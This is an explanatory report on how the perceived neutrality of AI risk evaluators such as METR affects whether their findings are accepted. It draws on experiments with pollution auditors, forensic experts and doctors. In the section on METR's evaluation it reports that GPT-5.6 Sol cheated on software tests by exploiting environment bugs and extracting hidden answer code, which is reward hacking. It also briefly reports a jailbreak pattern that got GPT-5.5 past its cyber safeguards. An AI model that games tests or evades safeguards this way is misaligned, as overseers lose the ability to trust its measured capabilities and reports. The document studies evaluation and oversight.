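# Perceived neutrality of AI risk evaluators and its effect on whether their findings are accepted

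## Who evaluates AI risk, and what neutrality and uptake mean

AI risk evaluation means finding out whether an AI system could do serious harm, or help someone do it, and whether its developer's safety claims hold up. An evaluator is anyone who tests systems for these risks or reviews the developer's claims, and reports the outcome. Evaluators might test how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, how well it attacks computer networks, or whether it could carry out AI research by itself. A third-party evaluator is neither the developer nor owned by the developer, even if the developer pays for the work. A dangerous-capability result is a finding on whether a model can cause or assist such harm.

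Hardly anyone who reads an evaluation can repeat it, because the tests take specialist staff, a lot of computing power and often a version of the model that the developer doesn't sell. So people judge the finding partly by who produced it, and they tend to confuse three questions: whether the evaluator is biased, whether people believe it is biased, and whether that belief changes what they do with the finding. An unbiased evaluator may still be widely distrusted, and a developer may distrust an evaluator but still fix the problem it found.

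### One evaluation from start to finish

METR is an American nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. In June 2026 it reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model. METR published the terms of the work along with the results, which makes the case unusually easy to follow.

OpenAI brought in METR as the outside evaluator before launch, according to R&D World. Companies usually initiate such evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes a practice in which companies choose the timing and depth of outside evaluations according to what they expect will be most informative. The company also chooses the task, which may be to check its own tests, test the same safety claim by different methods, or supply expertise it lacks. A developer with something to hide could therefore choose a lenient evaluator,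 ask a narrow question or bring the evaluator in late. Once a model is public, evaluators can test it without an invitation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, "no company involvement" in its list of past work.

OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. METR could read the raw chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI also sent written answers to a questionnaire about risk, a guide to its preferred test set-up, and reports of incidents inside the company. Whoever grants access strongly influences what the evaluator can find. For example, METR would have had little chance of noticing if OpenAI had left out an incident.

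METR's staff tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Their main measure is the time horizon, the length of software task, counted in the time a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model made this hard to measure by cheating, which for METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. If cheating counts as failure, as it does in METR's standard practice, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts as success, the time horizon is more than 270 hours. If METR excludes those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all of these numbers but considered none of them robust. The differences between them show that an evaluator who wanted to alarm or reassure people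 could do so through the choice of scoring rule, without falsifying anything.

Judging risk also takes more than a test score. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test, from an assessment, which is a broader judgement on whether the evidence supports a claim. METR's assessment was that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. Because its own measurement was in doubt, METR based this assessment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. This is probably the weakest step in the process, because OpenAI had the most to gain from a reassuring conclusion and provided part of the evidence for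 it.

METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR understood informally that the reviewers would look for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone, and it reports that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of their review. In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), such reviews cover factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, and a sample contract makes publication depend on OpenAI's written approval and treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. METR told its readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The company under test therefore had partial editorial control, the right to decide what a published evaluation says and what is removed from it.

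The nonprofit Transluce has editorial control over its report on a six-week pilot inside OpenAI. But according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

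METR's report appeared on 26 June, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to "trusted partners". The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* treated the cheating as the key finding and described its rate as the highest ever recorded among publicly tested models. METR's claim was narrower, covering only public models that METR had run with one set-up. METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught the bad behaviour and passed the incidents on, because this suggested to METR that the company would catch more serious problems.

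OpenAI decided whether to release the GPT-5.6 family. In its system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, it rated the family "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below "High" for self-improvement. It added safeguards to match these ratings. METR and OpenAI agreed on self-improvement, so an outsider can't tell whether METR's work had any effect.

METR asked readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight that the public could rely on. It had taken this position for years. On 30 May 2024 its founder, Beth Barnes, posted *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* in response to confusion about whether METR was an auditor. Barnes wrote that METR had not "audited" GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight or accountability. Those early tests were informal pilots. METR had no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies,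 and nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform a release. The GPT-4 testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) and never had the version that OpenAI released.

### Who the evaluators are

Developers' own teams carry out the basic assessments under the companies' safety frameworks. They have the most information and the most obvious stake in the outcome.

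Some outside evaluators work for pay. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly. The consulting firm Accenture entered the field in September 2026, when its AI business Faculty became an evaluator of Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). They plan embedded assessment, in which outsiders have much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees. Anthropic pays Accenture but said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, as Stanciuc noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

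METR is the best-known evaluator that refuses money from AI developers. It is funded by donations and a small income from a contract with the European AI Office, though it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Transluce also took no payment for its OpenAI pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

The main government testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), both called AI Safety Institutes until 2025. OpenAI reports that UK AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 past its safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. A government institute does not always control the tests it takes part in. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed three joint exercises by an international network of ten institutes.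 The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute contributed tasks, translations and annotation, but there is no record that it ran a model.

These kinds overlap. UK AISI is one of METR's funders. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, is one of four assessors named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but its work there is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he was otherwise positive about the choice of assessors (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

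### Independence in fact and in appearance

Companies have long paid the auditors who check their accounts, so accountants had to deal with this problem early. They distinguish two kinds of independence. An auditor is independent in fact if no interest in the outcome shapes the findings, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew all the auditor's ties would still trust the findings to be unbiased. An auditor who owns shares in a client may be honest, but the profession forbids the shareholding because outsiders can check whether it exists but not whether it influenced the findings.

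In this vocabulary, a conflict of interest is a tie that could sway judgement, whether or not it does. OpenAI's right to approve METR's text illustrates the difference between independence in fact and independence in appearance. If METR's account is right, OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, so METR remained independent in fact. The right of approval still made METR look somewhat less independent, and METR seems to have recognised this, since it disclosed the right for readers who would want to know.

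The reasonable outsider is hypothetical, though. Actual readers may know nothing about an evaluator's ties, or believe in ties that don't exist. Only surveys and experiments can show what readers believe, which is a separate question from what they ought to conclude.

The analogy with auditing has limits. Auditors of company accounts generally have a legal right to see the books and settled standards for judging them. AI evaluators mostly see only what the developer agrees to show, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that their tests lack technical standards. Adan and colleagues therefore define an independent evaluator as one that is free from undue influence, can run and repeat the tests, and can continue its work over time. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets similar minimum conditions for individual evaluations.

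### Six grounds of doubt

Critics doubt evaluators on six grounds: payment, shareholdings, personal ties, shared outlook, access dependence and the interest of a state.

Payment is the obvious threat to an evaluator's neutrality. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. Assessors therefore don't earn more for a favorable finding, but they may still hope for another contract. Owning shares ties an evaluator to the developer's fortunes more directly, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out equity in the company under evaluation. The prospect of being bought by the developer could have much the same effect. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

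Personal ties are marriages, friendships and job moves. A shared outlook is a common set of beliefs about AI. Critics who object to a shared outlook usually mean effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good per dollar or hour. Many of its members worry about AI catastrophe. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have raised both objections against METR.

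Access dependence means that the evaluator needs the developer's continued permission to see its models and records. An evaluator that refuses the developer's money can still depend on it in this way. Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave as examples free model access and donations from individual employees of AI companies. METR accepted such donations within limits at the time and has since ruled them out for employees of the leading developers, but it still receives free access. Adan and colleagues code a philanthropic grant as belonging to the evaluator for as long as it runs, but they code a provider's credits as giving only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them.

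A government institute avoids most of these problems, but its government may want domestic companies to win or a rival country's models to look unsafe. The government may also be a large customer for the systems the institute tests.

The grounds for doubting an evaluator's neutrality suggest different biases. Payment and dependence on access should make an evaluator lenient, a shared fear of catastrophe should make it severe, and a state's interest could do either. A finding against interest, meaning one that goes against what the evaluator's ties would lead people to expect, ought to carry extra weight, but which findings qualify depends on the bias the reader suspects. In METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, the record rate of cheating should impress readers who think METR is too close to OpenAI, while the low estimate of danger should impress those who think METR is a group of pessimists.

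### Uptake, and who is judging

Uptake is what an audience does with a finding. It comes in five degrees:

1. Ignored or disputed: the audience keeps silent or contests the finding, and nothing changes.
2. Acknowledged: the audience publicly grants the finding.
3. Document corrected: a system card, risk report or test method changes.
4. Decision changed: a developer delays a release or adds a safeguard, for instance, or a court rules differently.
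5. Written into a rule: the finding shapes a law, a standard or a binding company policy.

The scale measures conduct, and the cause of that conduct is often hard to identify. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledges that the model cheated on tasks, which looks like the second degree. But OpenAI's own monitoring had also found misbehaviour, so METR may not have influenced the admission. The effect of outside review is easier to trace for gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI made public. Outside reviewers criticised the company's method for estimating how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. OpenAI changed the method and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. That belongs at the third degree, since the company describes a better test but not a different decision about release. Uptake is hardest to see when a finding agrees with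 what the audience already intended to do.

Developers, courts and the public can reasonably put the same evaluator at different points on this scale. A developer can check a finding against its own logs, so it cares less about the evaluator's ties than about competence and discretion, though it also has a motive to look for faults in unfavorable findings. A court can order the disclosure of documents, put the evaluator under oath and let the other side cross-examine, so it can hear an interested witness and discount the testimony. Members of the public can do none of this. They usually learn of the finding from a headline, and who paid for it may be the only sign of its quality that they can judge.

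Having worked at a leading AI company can count for or against an evaluator. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing testing groups as too close to the top companies. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluate models.

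## How payment and loyalty change what evaluators report

A reader who suspects an evaluator of bias still has to decide how much to believe its findings. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives an exact answer if the reader can estimate how often the evaluator errs in each direction.

### A worked example

Suppose 30% of new models are dangerous, and an evaluator labels each one "safe" or "dangerous". A neutral evaluator labels 90% of the safe models "safe", but also mislabels 20% of the dangerous ones as "safe". Out of 1,000 models, it passes 630 of the 700 safe ones and 60 of the 300 dangerous ones, so about 9% of the 690 models it passes are dangerous. It labels the other 310 "dangerous" and is right about 240 of them, or about 77%.

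Suppose one biased evaluator is friendly to developers and rarely fails a model, while another is prone to alarm and rarely passes one.

| Evaluator | Says "safe" for safe models | Says "safe" for dangerous models | Chance of danger after "safe" | Chance of danger after "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 20% | 9% | 77% |
| Developer-friendly | 98% | 70% | 23% | 87% |
| Alarm-prone | 50% | 2% | 2% | 46% |

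A "safe" verdict from the friendly evaluator is weak evidence, since it lowers the chance of danger only from 30% to 23%. But its "dangerous" verdict is stronger evidence than the neutral evaluator's. The friendly evaluator fails 30% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones, a ratio of 15 to 1, while the neutral evaluator's ratio is 8 to 1. This is why a finding against the evaluator's own interest carries more weight, as does a "safe" verdict from the alarm-prone evaluator.

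The extra weight depends on the friendly evaluator hardly ever raising a false alarm. If it were also careless and failed 10% of safe models, a model it called "dangerous" would have about a 56% chance of being dangerous, well below the 77% for the neutral evaluator. So a finding that embarrasses whoever pays the evaluator deserves extra weight only if the evaluator is also competent.

Accusations of friendliness and of alarmism call for opposite corrections. Someone who learns that a supposedly neutral evaluator is friendly should raise their estimate of the danger, from 9% to 23% if the verdict was "safe" and from 77% to 87% if it was "dangerous". Someone who learns that it is alarm-prone should lower the estimate in both cases. An accusation of "bias" that doesn't specify the direction supports neither correction. A reader who thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be friendly or alarm-prone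 ends up at 17% after "safe" and 51% after "dangerous". Both figures are closer to the original 30% than they would be with a neutral evaluator, but the verdict is still informative, so this reader should not ignore it.

Nobody seems to know these error rates for AI evaluators. Researchers have measured something close to them in other professions.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996 a court scheme had required highly polluting plants there to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler emissions.

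The scheme barred an audit firm from serving a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements. The regulator thought the audits were useless for enforcement, so it reviewed them mostly as a formality. In this case people believed the evaluators were biased, and that belief did affect whether their findings were used.

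The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, roughly double what plants under the old rules reported paying.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
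- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end, the colleges also made backchecks at plants under the old rules, where auditors had no reason to expect them. Auditors at those plants had reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Auditors had put 73% of the readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the backchecks fell in that range.

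Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit, while the backchecks found about 44% of readings over it. If the auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit, they passed roughly 65% of those over it, which is close to the 70% of dangerous models that the developer-friendly evaluator passes in the worked example. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the same calculation gives a pass rate of 14% for readings over the limit. Auditors were still sometimes dishonest, reporting 39% of particle readings as just under the limit when the backchecks found 14% there.

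Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. This makes it hard to argue that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. Comparing these firms' reports directly with the backchecks gives an estimate in the same direction, but it is less precise and could be due to chance.

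The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread around their average). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants seem to have responded to honest audits only where the results were likely to lead to a penalty.

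The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them made reports more accurate. The accuracy bonus and the backchecks may each have helped, since reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when the bonus began, and auditors under the old rules became more accurate after a surprise backcheck. The researchers also argue that the rules depend on one another. Without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still win customers, and without checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. The Gujarat experiment therefore provides no evidence that pooled money, which Anthropic would prefer for AI evaluators, would work without random assignment and checks.

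### Forensic psychologists who believed they had a side

Auditors who write down readings they never took presumably know they are being dishonest, but experts can also favour a client while trying to be honest. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for the courts.

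Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the deception worked. The researchers offered free training in two standard risk-assessment tools to experts who would return a few weeks later to score case files for an out-of-state "justice system" at $100 a file. When the experts returned, a retired lawyer told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He gave each group about 15 minutes of encouragement suited to its side. Everyone then scored the same three main files, which came from real sex-offender cases. Only four of the 108 experts guessed that the job was fake.

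One of the tools, the PCL-R, is a checklist of psychopathic traits on which a score of 30 or more usually signals danger. Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution scored the offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they worked for the defence. When the researchers paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, as a trial would, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary measurement error should produce a gap that large, in that direction, in fewer than 3%. The effect was smaller on the other tool, the Static-99. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* attributes the difference to the Static-99's more structured scoring, which leaves less to the expert's judgement.

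The gap can't come from lawyers picking sympathetic experts, because the researchers assigned the sides at random. In real trials, experts' self-selection probably widens it. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whose work they would accept in death-penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, those eighteen averaged 2.0, the 140 who would work for anyone averaged 3.3, and the 42 who would refuse all such cases averaged 2.7. The numbers are small and reflect stated intentions, but they show how a profession's output could lean one way before any client pays anyone. Similar self-selection may well occur in AI evaluation, since people who fear a catastrophe have an extra reason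 to do the work.

Other studies have had mixed success reproducing the effect of being hired by one side. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of suspected child sexual abuse. Each participant first read a letter from the defence, the victim's lawyer or the court. Their ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly by side. But when they picked out the most important evidence, participants working for the defence chose more material that undermined the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer did, by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1. Participants working for the defence also found the case easier than those working for the court did, who had read a balanced letter.

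The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The experiment had fewer participants than planned, more than half were students, and they did the task online. Murrie and colleagues tested working professionals who believed the job was real, so their study is the better guide to what experts do in practice. But Otzipka and Volbert note that one earlier team produced the bias with letters from opposing sides, while another team using the same materials did not.

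The result on evidence selection matters for AI reports because two evaluators could reach the same overall rating but leave readers with very different impressions by featuring different tests. Otzipka and Volbert also tested a remedy by having half of their participants set out the evidence for and against each hypothesis in a grid, a method from intelligence analysis. This made no significant difference to the participants' ratings or their choice of evidence.

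### Bias that evaluators don't notice

After the experiment, Murrie and Boccaccini sent participants their scores so they could compare themselves with the others. According to Pacific Standard, they still saw the problem in other experts. Public employees thought private practitioners were vulnerable, older experts blamed younger ones, and newcomers blamed the experienced. The biased experts couldn't tell that they were biased, though some participants were right to see the problem in others, because the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert scored in a biased way.

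Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, describe a process they call "moral seduction", in which pressures to slant a conclusion build up so gradually that most professionals never notice them and sincerely regard their own judgement as sound. So even an honest auditor's assurance of independence deserves some scepticism. The same applies to METR's statement that no conclusion in its GPT-5.6 Sol report changed because of OpenAI's review. METR is well placed to know which sentences it altered, but much less able to know whether it wrote a milder draft because it expected the review.

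Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested for unconscious bias in 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The auditors approved the company's accounts 29% of the time when they imagined working for the company and 21% of the time when they imagined working for the investor. Their own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in approvals is modest, but it was produced by a line of text about an imaginary client. The auditors also had reason to guard against bias, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and because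 the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

Two laboratory experiments in the same paper tested whether people believe their own slanted judgements. In the first, 56 members of the public acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. They advised their clients openly, then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, with a bonus for coming close to an impartial expert panel's valuation of $14 million. In private, sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. These estimates should have converged if the agents had only been telling clients what they wanted to hear. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

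The type of pay made no significant difference to these private estimates. Agents leaned towards their clients whether they received a flat fee, shared in the client's gains or hoped the client would reward them with future business. The second laboratory experiment varied how well agents knew their clients, from anonymity to a few minutes of friendly conversation, and this had no significant effect either. Each combination of side and condition had only about nine agents, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay or friendship. The bias among agents on a flat fee is still informative, because they had nothing to gain from it.

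These results seem to conflict with those from Gujarat, where new incentives changed the reports a great deal. Bazerman, a co-author of both papers on auditors, had argued earlier that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved with a client. Duflo and colleagues treat their experiment as a test of that idea, and their results count against its strong form. The most likely explanation is that much of the false reporting in Gujarat was deliberate, so checks and bonuses could reduce it. The laboratory agents mostly didn't know how far off they were, and a bonus for accuracy did not correct their errors.

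Experience might reduce bias, but the evidence is mixed. *Can expertise mitigate auditors' unintentional biases?* describes a laboratory experiment in which expertise reduced unconscious bias when European auditors judged whether a company would stay in business. Among the forensic experts, however, experience was unrelated to the size of the gap.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

The hope of repeat business carries over most directly to AI evaluation. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that leading developers largely control who conducts a test, who pays for it and what becomes public. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives the example of Scale AI, which ranks language models from OpenAI and Cohere, both of which are its customers. The paper identifies a temptation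 to favor customers but does not show that any ranking was skewed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that payment should never depend on the result. OpenAI already follows this rule, but the rule doesn't stop a developer from changing evaluators. In Gujarat, 30 to 40 audit firms competed for hundreds of plants, and a dissatisfied plant could easily switch. AI has only a few specialist evaluators and a few leading developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation works better in concentrated markets, which might make AI evaluators more careful, though they add that American financial history is not reassuring. But losing OpenAI as a client would also hurt an AI evaluator far more than losing one textile plant hurt an auditor. Random assignment would be harder in AI because an evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems. For such settings, Duflo and colleagues propose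 assignments of more than a year.

The lack of an agreed correct answer is a bigger obstacle. Backchecks worked because two teams could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet. Parts of AI evaluation are similar. For example, a second team could repeat a random sample of the tests that check whether a given attack gets past a model's safeguards. But METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating, and a second team would also have had to choose a scoring rule. Judgements about whether a risk is acceptable are even harder to check. The forensic experts disagreed most on the tool that left more to judgement, and the accounting experiment used cases without clear answers. AI evaluators are therefore more likely to show bias in their overall assessments than in their test scores, and outsiders are less likely to catch bias in the assessments.

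None of these experiments rewarded evaluators with access instead of money. Paying fees from a central pool would change little for METR, which stands to lose early access to the next model rather than income. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research warning that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators who work by invitation can still face limits on what they report. The behavior of the flat-fee agents in the laboratory is a reason to doubt that refusing money removes loyalty. However, those agents had first argued for their client's side, which AI evaluators normally don't do.

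Limited access also causes errors. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have withheld details of their models and demanded very short turnaround times. An evaluator with a few days and incomplete information will miss more dangers than one with full access, however impartial it is. In the worked example, this would raise the share of dangerous models that get a "safe" verdict, as friendliness does. An outsider who sees only the verdicts can't tell whether an evaluator is lenient or badly informed. More access would fix the lack of information but might make evaluators more lenient, if working closely with a developer's staff breeds loyalty. Laboratory conversations lasting a few minutes provide very little evidence about the effect of spending months inside a company.

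### Tests on AI evaluators themselves

No known experiment measures whether payment, access or outlook biases the people who evaluate AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues list political and ideological conflicts among the subjects that need further research. Researchers could use the design that Murrie and colleagues used. They would give professional evaluators the same transcripts and test scores, tell some that the developer had commissioned the work and others that a government or a campaign group had, and compare the risk ratings. Including a campaign group would be especially useful because nearly all the evidence on auditors concerns leniency rather than alarmism.

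The closest existing tests concern software. Evaluators often use one language model to grade another's answers, and both may come from the same company. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether models from seven companies favoured their own company when judging answers. Estimated favouritism ranged from −0.005 for Anthropic's models to +0.016 for Alibaba's, and none of the estimates differed significantly from zero.

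*AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how safely AI agents act, used a panel of three models as judges. For each of four models that shared a maker with one of the judges, the researchers took 250 samples and replaced that judge with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The share of behaviour judged safe was between 0.4 and 2.0 percentage points higher with the original judge. All four differences point towards favouritism, but each is small enough to be chance, and replacing only one of three judges would dilute the measured effect of any bias. The result is also weak evidence about human evaluators, who have contracts and access to lose.

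## What readers believe when they learn who paid or who tested

The experiments on auditors and forensic experts measured what evaluators report. To measure what readers believe, researchers give different people the same finding and change only the name of whoever paid for or produced it. Nobody seems to have done this with a finding about an AI model's dangerous capabilities. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where doctors regularly read drug trials that the drug's maker paid for.

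### Doctors reading drug trials

In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) approached 503 American specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 took part. Each doctor read short summaries of three trials of invented drugs, such as "bondaglutaraz" for diabetes. One trial had strong methods, one middling and one weak, judged by criteria such as sample size, blinding and the number of patients who dropped out. One summary named a large drug company as the funder, one named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, and one named no funder. The researchers matched methods to funders at random.

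The doctors then rated each trial's rigour, their confidence in its results and their willingness to prescribe the drug. Compared with no funding line, naming a company as the funder lowered the odds of a higher rating by 37% for rigour, 29% for confidence and 32% for willingness to prescribe. The difference was larger when the comparison was with NIH funding, at 48% for willingness to prescribe (an odds ratio of 0.52). If half of the doctors would prescribe a drug after an NIH-funded trial, about a third would do so after an identical company-funded trial.

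The doctors also responded to the quality of a trial's methods. Compared with middling methods, strong ones tripled the odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe the drug, and weak ones lowered the odds by 36%. A company's name on the trial lowered the odds by roughly as much as weak methods did.

Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down good and bad industry trials alike. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether readers can learn something from the funding source that they can't learn from the summary. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the journal that published the study, argued in an accompanying editorial, *Believe the Data*, that readers should judge a trial by its design and data. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) defended the doctors' skepticism. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*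 lists problems that readers can't see in a summary, including withheld data, unpublished negative results and ghostwritten papers. If these are more common in industry research, some discount is rational, though nobody knows how large it should be.

This defence of the doctors seems right, though incomplete. Good methods protect against sloppy measurement, but a reader can't tell from them whether the company ran a second trial and hid the results. An AI evaluation can also leave things out, such as tests that the evaluator ran but didn't report, or passages that the developer had removed. A reader who discounts a careful evaluation as much as a careless one isn't necessarily being lazy.

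The size of the effect is less certain. As NEJM points out, the participants knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying reactions to funding. Some may have answered the way they thought a sceptical doctor should. Two later randomised trials found much smaller effects. In 2014 *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that labels for funding or conflicts of interest had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. In 2019 *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* presented Dutch psychiatrists with a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug. Disclosing industry funding had no detectable effect on how reliable or relevant they found the results.

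The psychiatrists read the summary more critically when the drug had worked, regardless of who had paid for the trial, so they were not simply credulous. Those who received visits from drug representatives or took company money found the trial more credible than colleagues without such ties did. Readers' own ties predicted their belief in the results, but the trial's funding did not. This suggests that readers will not all make the same adjustment when an evaluator's funding is disclosed.

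### Disclosure can make the advice worse

Disclosure also affects the person who discloses. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each estimator received advice from another student who had examined the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. The researchers told half of the estimators whose advisers earned more from high estimates how their adviser was paid.

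| Adviser's pay | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For a high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For a high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, and they went about $6 below the advice instead of about $3. But the advisers had raised their advice by $4, so the estimators who knew about the conflict still ended up with slightly higher figures than those who didn't.

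Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest that the advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or because they felt less guilty about exaggerating once the estimators had been warned. The estimators probably found it hard to ignore a number once they had heard it, even if they distrusted it.

The result casts doubt on whether disclosing funding and access in a report resolves an AI evaluator's conflict of interest. It doesn't show that evaluators who make such disclosures slant their reports. The student advisers were anonymous and played a short game, while METR puts its name on every report and would suffer if another group caught it exaggerating. The estimators' difficulty in correcting for a disclosed conflict probably applies better to AI evaluation. METR told readers that OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions, but readers can't work out from that whether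 to adjust the estimated risk by, say, ten percentage points.

Disclosing a conflict of interest may even raise trust, because an admission that sounds honest can reassure people about a conflict that should worry them. The Incidental Economist's review of earlier work mentions several studies in which patients trusted their doctors more after the doctors disclosed a conflict.

### Experts who share the reader's values

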